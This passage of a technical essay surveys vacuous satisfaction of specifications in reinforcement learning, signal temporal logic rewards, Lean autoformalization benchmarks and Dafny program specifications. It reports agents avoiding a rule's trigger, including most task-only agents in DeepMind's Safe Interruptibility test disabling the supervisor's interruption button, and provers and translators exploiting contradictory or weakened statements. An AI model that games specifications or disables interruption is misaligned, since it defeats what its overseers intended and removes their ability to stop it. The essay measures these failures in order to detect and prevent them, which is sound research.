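Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 100 runs, avoids *act* in 50, and visits *act* and then *reset* in 30. The clause mattered in 30 of the 80 successes, so V = 1 − 30/80 = 0.625. Counting only successes keeps a policy from looking non-vacuous just because it usually fails. If a policy never succeeds, the score is undefined.

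An agent may score 1 even if it had no alternative. To account for this, Bacchiani computes an environmental floor, the lowest vacuity that any policy could have while satisfying the formula with at least a given probability. The floor on this grid is 0, because the path through *act* and *reset* always satisfies the formula. If a wall surrounded *act*, the floor would be 1. Subtracting the floor from the score gives the vacuity that the agent could have avoided.

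The floor distinguishes two of the hospital robots that the original formula treats alike. On the ward where nobody ever calls, every policy satisfies the formula vacuously, so the floor is 1. The robot that disables the call button has the same score as the robot on that ward, but its floor is 0 if patients would otherwise call, because it could have left the button alone and answered their calls. This works only if the model includes the button.

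A third measure compares the vacuity of policies that perform about equally well. Two policies match if their probabilities of satisfying the formula differ by at most 0.02 and their task rewards differ by at most 5% of the possible range. A policy's excess is its vacuity minus the average vacuity of the policies that match it.

### What changed with the reward

The grid is a version of FrozenLake, a standard practice environment. Bacchiani trained agents on it with three rewards: one for the task alone, one for satisfying the formula, and that same reward with shaping added. Each reward had 50 training runs with different random seeds.

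| Reward | Average excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |
| Satisfying the formula | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| Satisfying the formula, with shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

The agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula were the most likely to make the reset clause irrelevant. But each policy is scored relative to a group that includes policies from all three rewards, so the averages nearly cancel, and a negative average doesn't mean that the agents usually visited *act*.

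The grid is deterministic, so a fixed policy always takes the same path and its vacuity is either 0 or 1. This lets us count the policies that avoided *act*. Of the 50 policies rewarded only for satisfying the formula, 44 had positive excess, which means they avoided *act*. The three averages then imply that 24 of the 50 policies trained with shaping also avoided it, so shaping reduced avoidance from 88% to 48%. Of the 50 task-only policies, whose reward ignored the formula, 49 satisfied it anyway, and the averages imply that 28 of those avoided *act*.

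The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the difference. One plausible explanation is that agents move partly at random early in training. An agent that visits *act* may earn nothing because it doesn't find *reset* before the episode ends. The other path doesn't require finding *reset*, so it looks better at first, and an agent that already earns the full reward has little reason to explore further. With shaping, the agent gets credit for *reset* immediately, which may help it learn sooner that the path through *act* works too.

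Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, a second learning algorithm, and other training settings. But the experiment covers only one clause on one small grid. It is also the only case in the study where equally good policies differed in vacuity depending on the reward. All the environments are small enough for the learner to store a separate value for every situation and action. For large neural networks, researchers could still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs, but the floor and the matched comparisons would become approximations.

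In a version of Taxi, another standard environment, the agent must visit a maintenance location if it has entered a maintenance-warning situation. Every agent avoided the warning, whatever its reward, so the maintenance clause never applied. Bacchiani concludes that the environment, not the reward, determines the clause's role. The evidence is weaker than on FrozenLake because each reward had only five training runs. The agents may all have avoided the warning because they had no alternative, or because avoidance was the easiest behaviour to learn. A floor of 1 would settle which explanation is correct, but uniform behaviour also counts as sufficient evidence in the audit.

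Results varied more in the other environments. In a water-tank model, the agents trained on the formula used the clauses about switching the valve in every successful run. In an office where the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, each order went unused in roughly half of the policies, with no clear difference between the rewards.

On two larger grids, vacuity hardly arose as a problem without shaping, because most agents never satisfied the formula. On the first grid, all 28 training runs failed when agents were rewarded only for satisfying the formula, even though some runs lasted two million episodes. With shaping, all 28 succeeded within 3,000 episodes. On the second grid, none of the 11 runs succeeded without shaping, and all 11 succeeded with it. A designer who worries about avoidance therefore can't treat shaping as optional, since without it the agent may never learn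 to satisfy the formula.

One environment closely resembles the hospital with the call button. In Safe Interruptibility, which DeepMind designed as a safety test, a supervisor can interrupt the agent on its way to a goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Of the 50 agents rewarded only for the task, 47 pressed it. Bacchiani's formula for this environment is F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed. None of the 100 agents trained on it, with or without shaping, pressed the button. They reached the goal in only half their runs, which is the most this environment allows without pressing the button. So a separate clause that protects the channel can work, at least when its author anticipated the button.

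### Training again without the clause

Bacchiani proves that one cannot always tell whether a clause influenced training by removing it, training new agents and comparing them with the old ones.

Removing the reset clause from the full FrozenLake specification leaves a weaker formula, F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Every run that satisfies the full specification also satisfies the weaker formula. If a policy satisfies the full specification with certainty, it is therefore optimal for both rewards, because no policy can do better than certainty. Reward shaping doesn't help, because it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

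Both paths on the grid are optimal under both formulas. If agents trained with the clause choose one path more often than agents trained without it, the difference may only reflect which of several optimal policies each agent happened to find. A retrained agent that visited *act* and skipped *reset* would be more informative, because no optimal policy for the strong formula does that.

By the theorem, the formula reward has the same best policies with and without shaping, so the gap between 44 and 24 avoiders in the main FrozenLake result also reflects how learners choose among equally good policies. Shaping changed which policies these learners found, but the result does not show that either reward gave avoidance a higher return.

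Bacchiani then ran an experiment to which the theorem doesn't apply. One group of agents had to visit *act*, and the other had to avoid it. Neither formula implies the other, an agent can satisfy either with certainty, and both allow the same task reward. All 50 agents in each group learned to satisfy their own formula. A statistical measure of how much the two groups differed in the places they visited was 0.618, while random variation between seeds would rarely push it above 0.026 (p = 0.0005).

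This confirms that the measure detects an influence on training when there is one. But agents rewarded for visiting a square could be expected to behave differently from agents rewarded for avoiding it, and the experiment does not show how much the reset clause influenced the agents in the original comparison.

### A screen of 173 published specifications

A second problem with removing clauses is that the altered formula may not isolate the clause. Bacchiani checked for this in 173 specifications from two earlier reinforcement learning projects, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from Reward Machines. The specifications contain 4,526 subformula occurrences, and a program replaced each one in turn in the way that weakens the formula.

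Only 631 occurrences, about 14%, passed the screen. The program flagged 3,482 for collisions, meaning that weakening one part produced the same formula as weakening another, and 1,297 as necessary to the whole formula, as *goal* is in F goal. Some had both problems.

Collisions are easy to produce. In G(act → F reset), replacing either *reset* or *F reset* with "true" gives the same result, because F true is itself true. Training an agent on that result can't show which of the two parts mattered. Specifications have an average of 26 occurrences each, so many of the collisions probably come from nested parts like these. Such collisions don't indicate a fault in the specification.

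The screen measures how often the simplest version of the remove-and-retrain experiment would be invalid on formulas that researchers use. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the 14% isn't the share of clauses that matter, and the other 86% aren't necessarily vacuous.

### Rewards for staying away from the trigger

The rewards so far depend on whether a run satisfies the formula. Another common way to make rewards less sparse is to measure how well the run satisfies it. Signal temporal logic allows this because its basic statements compare measured quantities with thresholds. The resulting number, called robustness, is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it.

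*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the standard scoring rules. A statement that a value v is at least ε scores v − ε. "Not" changes the sign of a score, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" (G) takes the lowest score in the run, and "eventually" (F) takes the highest.

Since p → q is equivalent to ¬p ∨ q, a conditional scores

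max(−score of p, score of q)

Consider the rule "if speed exceeds 100 km/h, brake", where the car counts as braking when the driver presses the pedal at least 20% of the way down. At each moment, the rule's score is the larger of 100 − speed and pedal − 20.

| Speed | Pedal | 100 − speed | Pedal − 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0% | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 120 | 50% | −20 | 30 | 30 |
| 99 | 0% | 1 | −20 | 1 |
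| 60 | 0% | 40 | −20 | 40 |
| 0 | 0% | 100 | −20 | 100 |

A car at 60 scores 40 without braking, more than a car that brakes firmly at 120. A parked car gets the highest possible score. A yes-or-no reward would score avoiding the trigger and complying with the clause equally, but this reward keeps rising as the car slows, even when it is already well below the limit. A second clause that requires the car to reach its destination would stop it from parking, but the car might still drive more slowly than intended.

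The ranking also depends on the units. If the engineer measures speed in metres per second, the limit becomes 27.8 and a car at 60 km/h scores only 11.1. Braking at 120 km/h still scores 30, so it now ranks above driving at 60 km/h, although the rule has the same meaning.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement learning with temporal logic rewards*, proposed robustness as a reward partly to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designer didn't intend. They used it to teach a Baxter robot to place toast. For a goal such as "get within a centimetre of the plate", robustness rewards progress toward what the designer wants. But when the goal is a conditional, the agent can raise the score either by working toward making the "then" part true or by working toward making the "if" part false.

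Researchers still use this measure in reinforcement learning. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines a version of the logic that has "not", "and" and "until" but no separate conditional. An engineer would write the rule as ¬(p ∧ ¬q), whose score is −min(score of p, −score of q). This equals the earlier score, so rewriting the conditional doesn't remove the problem.

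### Separating the trigger from the response

*Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in testing car components. In its example, a system must grant every request within two time units, and both signals count only at a level of 4 or more. The requests in one run exceed the threshold by 1, and the grants fall short by 3. The ordinary score is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to weaken the requests until they no longer count. If the request were a patient's call and the robot could influence its volume, this score would reward the robot for making the call quieter.

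Their remedy is to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs. Output robustness treats the inputs as fixed, so it measures only the response, and the run above scores −3. A separate number, input vacuity, measures how far the inputs are from making the requirement matter. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, built both scores into a monitoring tool for robots and other physical systems. They illustrate the difference with a similar rule, whose threshold is 3:

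| Run | Ordinary score | Output robustness |
|---|---|---|
| a request, and a grant 3 above the threshold | 3 | 3 |
| no request; the signal stays 1 below the threshold | 1 | +∞ |
| a strong request, and a grant 2 too low | −2 | −2 |
| a request 1 above the threshold, and a grant 2 too low | −1 | −2 |

The infinite score marks the second run as vacuous, because no change to the grants could make it fail.

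Ferrère and colleagues tested output robustness on falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. Their specification for an engine model required that a sudden accelerator pedal movement of more than 10 degrees not disturb the fuel mixture too much. With the pedal angle in degrees, output robustness and the ordinary score led the search to the same violation. They then changed the unit to full revolutions, which made the threshold 0.028. While the pedal was at rest, the ordinary score could not exceed 0.028, however large the later movement, so it stayed at 0.028 for all 100 attempts and could not guide the search. With output robustness, the search found a violation after 88 attempts. On a larger model of a fuel-cell system, neither score led to a violation.

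A search for violations looks for low scores, while a learning agent is trained to make the score high. If output robustness were used unchanged as the reward, an agent that prevents all requests would receive an infinite reward. A designer would have to replace the infinity with a finite number, which raises the same problem as the neutral point in a ranking of fires. The robot gains by preventing calls if a run without calls earns more than a run with a well-answered call, and by provoking them if it earns less.

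Declaring inputs and outputs doesn't help with the speeding car either. The driver controls both the speed and the brake, so both are outputs, and output robustness is the same as the ordinary score. Ferrère and colleagues point out that the condition of a natural requirement may depend on the system's own output, and they count it as a strength that their measures apply to any formula. But the measures only separate the system from its environment, so they can't separate the two halves of a conditional when the agent controls both.

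A different scoring rule removes the reward for distance. The graded logic in *Being correct is not enough* (2021) gives a conditional the highest value whenever the consequent's value is at least as high as the antecedent's, and otherwise gives it the consequent's value. If the antecedent is completely false, the conditional already has the highest value, so a car gains nothing by slowing from 60 to 30. But avoiding the condition and responding to it then score equally again. The logic was also designed for verification, which doesn't need a score that guides a learner.

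Neural networks that learn from logical rules have a related problem. A network can make the rule "if this is a patient in distress, raise the alarm" truer either by raising the alarm more readily or by ceasing to recognise distress. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) measures how much of the training signal goes to each half of a conditional. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports a strong imbalance between the halves and proposes a family of "sigmoidal" implications to counter it.

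One can also leave the score alone and look for vacuous runs separately. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls a signal vacuous if it satisfies an altered formula in which the condition never happens. According to Ferrère and colleagues, Dokhanchi and colleagues use a related idea in falsification, first searching for inputs that meet the condition and only then for a bad response.

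Bacchiani similarly recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger and, when two policies perform equally well, choosing or retraining toward the one that uses the clause. The second recommendation is wrong for a rule like "if you break it, mend it", where the owner hopes the agent will avoid the trigger. Forcing the trigger is useful for both kinds of rule. If some practice episodes begin with a patient already calling, the robot can earn its reward in those episodes only by coming. In the other episodes, disabling the button may still be the easier way to satisfy the formula.

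Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), treats avoidance itself as the fault. Many norms have exceptions, and an agent can escape a norm by bringing about one of them, as a robot might set off a fire alarm because the alarm unlocks a forbidden door. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to reduce it in learning agents. The test scenarios vary whether the agent or something else cancels the norm, and whether the agent could have reached its goal while obeying the norm. Some add a second goal that the agent can reach only by passing through a state that cancels the norm. The agent may then have a legitimate reason to enter that state, but a rule that punished every cancelled norm would still punish the agent.

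## Mathematical statements translated into Lean

Programs that search for proofs, like learning agents, tend to find the easiest way to satisfy a formula. In mathematics the formula is the statement of a theorem, and if someone translates the theorem badly, the easiest proof may exploit the mistake. Researchers have probably measured such mistakes more thoroughly in mathematics than anywhere else, because they have thousands of statements in both English and formal versions, and a program can often determine whether the formal version is true.

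Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement, but the kernel has no access to the English problem, so it can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Machine translation from English into Lean is a form of autoformalization. The translator usually writes only the statement, with the placeholder *sorry* where the proof should go, and a second program, the prover, tries to replace the placeholder with a proof.

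A theorem in Lean consists of hypotheses followed by a conclusion, so it is one long conditional. Strengthening a hypothesis or weakening the conclusion makes the theorem easier to prove. The opposite changes make it harder to prove and sometimes make it false.

### A word with period zero

CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, includes one from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, whose minimal period is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that W has at least n ubiquitous words.

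An early Lean version had three hypotheses:

- N > 2ⁿ;
- W has period N;
- for every natural number N′ < N, W does not have period N′.

The third was supposed to make N the minimal period. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain how it made the theorem worthless. In Lean, "W has period c" means that moving c letters along the word always gives the same letter.

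1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so N is at least 3.
2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0 is less than N. By the third hypothesis, W does not have period 0.
3. But moving 0 letters along a word always leads to the same letter, so every word has period 0.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

A model found this argument and proved the theorem in about ten lines, without using any property of ubiquitous words. The kernel correctly accepted the proof. The statement only needed 0 < N′ < N in place of N′ < N, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

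The "for all" in this example ranged over one number too many, whereas in most of the earlier examples of vacuous truth it ranged over too few things. Because this "for all" was part of a hypothesis, the extra case made the theorem easier to prove.

Two reasonable conditions can also contradict each other. Another problem concerns positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, where aₙ₊₁ = a₁ so that a sum can wrap around. The translator put all n + 1 numbers in one list and required the whole list to be strictly increasing and its last entry to equal its first. No list with two or more entries meets both conditions. The source includes both, but it requires only the first n numbers to be increasing.

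The choice of number system can make a hypothesis impossible to satisfy. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoformalizers preserve errors, which matters to anyone who uses them to check a chain of reasoning. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that experts had marked as correct, altered each one to make it invalid, and had a prover try to prove the Lean translations. In one example, they changed a 45 to 51 in a step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5. The equation has a real solution, about 1.46, but the autoformalizer Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the false claim became provable. When Kimina translated the original step, it made x a real number.

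Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for any translation that turns an invalid step into a provable statement. All four specialised autoformalizers they tested did this often. Goedel, which was the best of the four at translating valid steps, did it most on the three harder of the four datasets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that silent correction is a side effect of training, since developers fine-tune the specialised systems to produce correct Lean.

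### Conclusions that ask for nothing

A theorem can also be trivial because its conclusion is too weak. Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that a group with a certain property exists. If the translator writes only ∃x, True, any object proves the theorem.

In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) searched for such statements in machine translations of all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's graduate textbook *Abstract Algebra*. They used simple text patterns to find ∃x, True and ∃x, x = x, and, separately, theorems whose whole conclusion is "True". They also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether each file was faithful to its exercise.

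| Model | Declarations | Vacuous existentials | Conclusion is "True" | Files judged vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,679 | 54 | 12 | 2.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 3,858 | 6 | 3 | 1.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 2,334 | 66 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3,340 | 27 | 5 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 2,009 | 2 | 85 | 20.2% |

Vacuous existentials make up about 1% of the declarations. When the models fail, Goedel tends to keep the "there exists" and drop the property, while DeepSeek-R1 drops the whole conclusion.

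The judge flagged a quantifier in the wrong direction in only 59 of about 10,400 files, but a missing hypothesis in 1,639. This suggests plain quantifier mistakes are rare in this material, but Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, and language models may miss such mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also tried Codex, a coding agent based on GPT-5, which read Lean's error messages and tried again until Lean accepted the file or the budget ran out. Lean accepted at least one statement for 95.5% of the exercises, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5 on its own. The share of files judged faithful rose only from 45.1% to 51.2%, and the share judged vacuous rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. The judge also found more conclusions that were too weak, 338 compared with 189. A likely reason is that weaker statements give Lean less to reject, and nothing in the loop compared the file with the exercise.

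The 430 statements in the released dataset are more reliable, because two mathematicians checked each one. One exercise asks for the order of each element of the integers modulo 12, which is the smallest positive number of copies of the element that sum to zero. If the dataset leaves the answers blank for the solver to fill in, a solver can define the answer for i as "the order of i" and prove the theorem in one line. This resembles the self-attesting gates, where the agent supplied the value under test. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a separate program that checks the form of the answers.

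### When two minus three is zero

Lean requires a function to return a value for every input, so its mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns conventional values where mathematicians leave an operation undefined. Division by zero gives zero, as does the square root of a negative number. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions cause no contradictions, but they can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook.

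Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. The theorem is that M is a proper subset of N. The translator used natural numbers throughout, so whenever 4b is greater than b², the subtraction gives zero:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
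| b² − 4b + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| the same in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The true N contains these numbers and 1, so M is a proper subset of N. Lean's N is missing both 1 and 2, so it is a proper subset of M. The translation therefore turns a true theorem into a false statement, and the reverse inclusion holds instead.

Lean's convention for subtraction sometimes exposes a condition missing from the source. One exercise from Dummit and Foote asks for a proof that, for an odd prime p and a positive whole number n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. The exercise makes sense only if n is at least 2, but the book doesn't state this condition. With n = 1 and p = 3, Lean computes 1 − 2 as 0, so the exponent is 3⁰ = 1, and 4 does leave remainder 1 on division by 3. Aristotle, a theorem-proving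 system made by the company Harmonic, found this counterexample, and Lee and colleagues added the missing condition.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults and ran them on five benchmarks. One checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator of each division isn't zero, and reports the division if it can't. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and a third searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Across 13 released versions of the benchmarks, with 10,318 problems, the programs reported 4,833 findings and produced machine-checkable certificates for 398 of them.

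Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are of the same benchmark, miniF2F, and the audit did not remove duplicates, so one fault may be counted several times. Most of the findings are warnings about arithmetic. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings by hand, 42 were real problems.

Half of the certificates, 199, concern a different fault, all of them in the benchmark ProverBench. Its files declare some statements as axioms, which a prover may cite without proof. Another 79 are counterexamples, which leaves at most 120 for contradictory hypotheses and everything else. These programs therefore detect contradictions in around 1% of problems or less, but they use only basic simplification and arithmetic and would miss anything subtle.

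Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could find errors of meaning in 92 problems with known labels, asking about one category of error at a time. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 only if both are perfect. For errors in quantifiers and indexing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.33. Both models did worse, at 0.18 and 0.15, on a category that includes wrong connectives and contradictory premises. False alarms account for much of the low scores. Over all categories, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

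Newer models seem to do better, at least on planted errors. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, altered the quantifiers or the limiting behaviour in 16 correct statements, and GPT-5.5 rejected 14 of them. It only had to object to the statement, which is easier than naming the type of error. It also rejected eight of the 40 original statements, of which only two were wrong.

Faults in a benchmark can lower or raise a prover's score. Unprovable statements lower it because they add impossible problems to the total. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with unprovable formal statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of them before the correction, and afterwards solved three and two respectively. Weakened statements raise the score. The provers' pass rates fell when the researchers used a corrected version of the benchmark ProofNet, in which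 people had repaired such statements. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects can partly cancel.

It isn't always obvious which kind a fault belongs to. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier, as when a translator drops a problem's question about when equality holds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class missing hypotheses with these omissions, but a theorem with fewer hypotheses is stronger. One of their main examples is an exercise on linear maps whose translation omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They write that the result then need not hold, but it does, because Mathlib assumes the axiom of choice, which gives every subspace a complement. The translation is still a true theorem, but proving it requires more than the exercise did.

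Weakened statements can go unnoticed for a long time because they cause no errors. In 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, without human help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. The proof is valid, but it settles only the weaker statement. No hypothesis was contradictory, so a check for vacuity would have found nothing wrong, but a proof that is far too short for an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement. The mathematician Boris Alexeev, who used ChatGPT and Aristotle to formalize solutions to about ten Erdős problems, found other faults in the same way, including a condition m ≠ 0 that should have been n ≠ 0.

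### Comparing a translation with a trusted one

If a correct formal statement already exists, one could test a new translation by proving that each implies the other. But this test accepts almost anything a prover can prove. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Both are true, so each implies the other, and neither proof needs to use its premise. A stronger prover makes the test worse, because it can prove more unrelated statements separately.

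Li and colleagues therefore restrict how one statement may lead to the other. Each step must rearrange the logic, rewrite a part using an equation or equivalence from the library, change a variable, or weaken the statement in one of a few fixed ways. A chain of such steps must exist in both directions. Their program then examines the proof that Lean checks, to see whether the proof used the starting statement. This is close to vacuity detection, since it tests whether the antecedent of a true conditional mattered.

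On 1,303 pairs of statements, Li and colleagues' search found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and accepted none that their own corrected labels marked as different. An earlier method, BEq+, found 61.8%, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. On 100 non-equivalent pairs assembled to test such methods, BEq+ accepted 54 and the new search accepted none. Li and colleagues also let a language model write the proofs. With two of their four prompts, it proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs, so plain logical equivalence is weak evidence that two statements mean the same thing. When they also checked the form of the proof, they accepted none of those pairs.

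A mistaken translation still passes this check if the trusted statement contains the same mistake. Most new statements have no trusted version to compare with, and someone writing down a preference usually doesn't have one either.

### Replacing the conclusion

Back-translation checks a Lean statement without needing a trusted formal statement to compare it with. One language model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the comments in the file, and another compares the result with the original mathematical statement. Mei and Douglas use this method for their translation of the *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, a reference work with 8,833 numbered equations. They combine it with a direct comparison by a language model, a numerical check that evaluates both sides of an identity at sample points, and a check for vacuity.

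One part of the vacuity check takes a finished proof and replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque symbol, a proposition with no stated properties. If the proof still compiles, it didn't depend on the original conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The model's proof about periodic words would fail this check, since it would work for any conclusion. Model checkers do much the same when they replace the "then" part of a conditional with "false".

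Mei and Douglas developed the check because of a case involving the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of a complex number z = x + iy. The reference work lists its zeros with positive x and y in order of increasing absolute value, and describes how x and y behave far along the list. The Lean version assumed that a sequence contains all of these zeros and that their real parts x strictly increase. But far from the origin there are zeros with arbitrarily small y. By symmetry, if x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix, so there are also zeros with arbitrarily small real parts. Whichever zero comes first in the sequence, others have smaller real parts, and the sequence can't contain them. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and the claim about distant zeros follows vacuously.

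Ordering the zeros by absolute value would not repair the hypotheses if the order had to be strict, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value.

Back-translation and every other method that Mei and Douglas compared judged this statement faithful, and the proof compiled. The English version presumably sounded right, since "in order of increasing real part" looks like a harmless variation to a reader who doesn't know where the zeros are. This case inspired the check, so the check's success on it is not independent evidence of how well the check works.

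Mei and Douglas tested the combination of all their checks on three collections of statements. They report how many of the accepted statements were wrong, and how many correct statements the checks flagged:

| Collection | Wrong among accepted | Correct but flagged | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own library | 4.8% | 45.1% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
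| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 38.4% | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.7% | 14.8% | 8.0% |

With the checks, a user gets fewer wrong statements but has to review many more correct ones. In the first collection, the checks flag nearly half of the correct statements for review. The extra reviewing may be acceptable for a library that thousands of later proofs will depend on.

Beyond Compilation and ProofNet contain no proofs, so the vacuity check could not use the opaque conclusion there and could only look for statements that a trivial proof method settles. Even in Mei and Douglas's own library, the check flagged none of the 20 statements in which they had planted impossible hypotheses, presumably because these also came without proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected all 20. That collection also favours the combined method, because the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of its 289 incorrect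 statements.

However, many of the flags on "correct" statements in Beyond Compilation were justified. Experts found real defects in 61 of the flagged statements and judged only 35 to be false alarms. In 43 of the 61, the defect was in the English source. One source claims that a certain error in approximating a function is at most C|z|ᵐ⁺¹ for some constant C. For the function eᶻ and m = 1, the error is exactly |z|, and no constant C makes |z| ≤ C|z|² true for all z close to zero. The Lean version reproduces the false claim accurately, so GPT-5.5 classified it as faithful, and only the numerical check detected the defect.

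The opaque conclusion also tests the proof directly and the statement only indirectly. If the hypotheses contradict each other but the proof never uses the contradiction, replacing the conclusion breaks the proof, and the theorem passes the check. The Dafny check that adds *assert false* is more demanding in this respect because the verifier searches for a contradiction itself.

### A theorem that may apply to nothing

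This gap matters for large formalizations. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) prove that every complete positive quaternionic Kähler manifold in these dimensions belongs to a known family, the Wolf spaces. Positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds are a class of curved spaces whose dimension is a multiple of four. As an extra check on the proof, the team formalized part of it in about 240,000 lines of Lean. Mathlib lacks much of the geometry, so they added around 500 definitions and took up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses.

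They call vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation can't rule out, and describe two ways it could happen. Their definitions might be impossible to satisfy, so that the theorem applies to no space. Or one of the results from the literature might be false as they stated it in Lean, so that nobody could supply the hypotheses. In either case the proof could consist of ordinary geometric reasoning that never uses the contradiction, so the opaque-conclusion check would find nothing.

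Constructing a Wolf space in Lean and proving that it meets the definitions would exclude the first possibility. The theorem would then apply to at least one space, much as a witness in model checking shows that a formula isn't vacuous. Daura Serrano and colleagues have not done this. To save work, they proved only that the spaces are symmetric, so they didn't have to define the Wolf spaces. Excluding the second possibility requires proving the borrowed results in Lean or checking them against examples.

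Daura Serrano and colleagues' evidence is therefore indirect. An earlier version had 48 borrowed results. They had an agent based on GPT-6 Astra try for several hours to either refute one of these or prove the conjecture in the next dimension. They considered that proof out of reach, but a false borrowed result might have made it easy. The agent failed to prove the stronger theorem, but it found that two of the 48 were wrong. In one case the published statement was false, and in the other the Lean version didn't match the publication. They repaired both and then proved most of the borrowed results in Lean, which reduced the number to 17. They point out that such a proof shows that a result is true as formalized, but the formalized statement may still differ from the published one.

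They also compared the formal proof with their manuscript and found small errors in the manuscript, which they would not expect if the formal theory were only vacuously true. They consider a hidden vacuity no more likely than a mistake in their ordinary proof. This judgement is reasonable, though it rests partly on a search by a language model. The Wolf spaces still have to be constructed in Lean, and they rank this above further reducing the number of borrowed results.

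## Program specifications that wrong programs satisfy

A program specification is a conditional, like a Lean theorem. Its precondition is a hypothesis about the input, and its postcondition is a conclusion about the output. A program satisfies the specification if, whenever the input meets the precondition, the program finishes with an output that meets the postcondition. This conditional can also be true for the wrong reasons, so a program can do the wrong thing even though a computer has proved that it satisfies its specification.

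### Return the largest number

In Dafny, the author writes the precondition after the word *requires* and the postcondition after *ensures*. The verifier works out which logical statements must hold for the program to meet its specification, and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. If Z3 proves them all, the program satisfies the postcondition on every input that meets the precondition, including inputs that nobody has tested. Here is a specification for a method that returns the largest number in a list:

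```
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |nums| && nums[i] == result
```

The list must contain at least one number, no number in it may exceed the result, and the result must be in the list. The table shows which results different postconditions allow for the list 5, 3, 7.

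| Postcondition | Results allowed | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| none | every whole number | any that finishes without crashing |
| the result is at least 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | always return 0 |
| no number in the list exceeds the result | 7, 8, 9, … | return the largest number plus 1 |
| the result is in the list | 3, 5, 7 | return the first number |
| both of the previous two | 7 | none |

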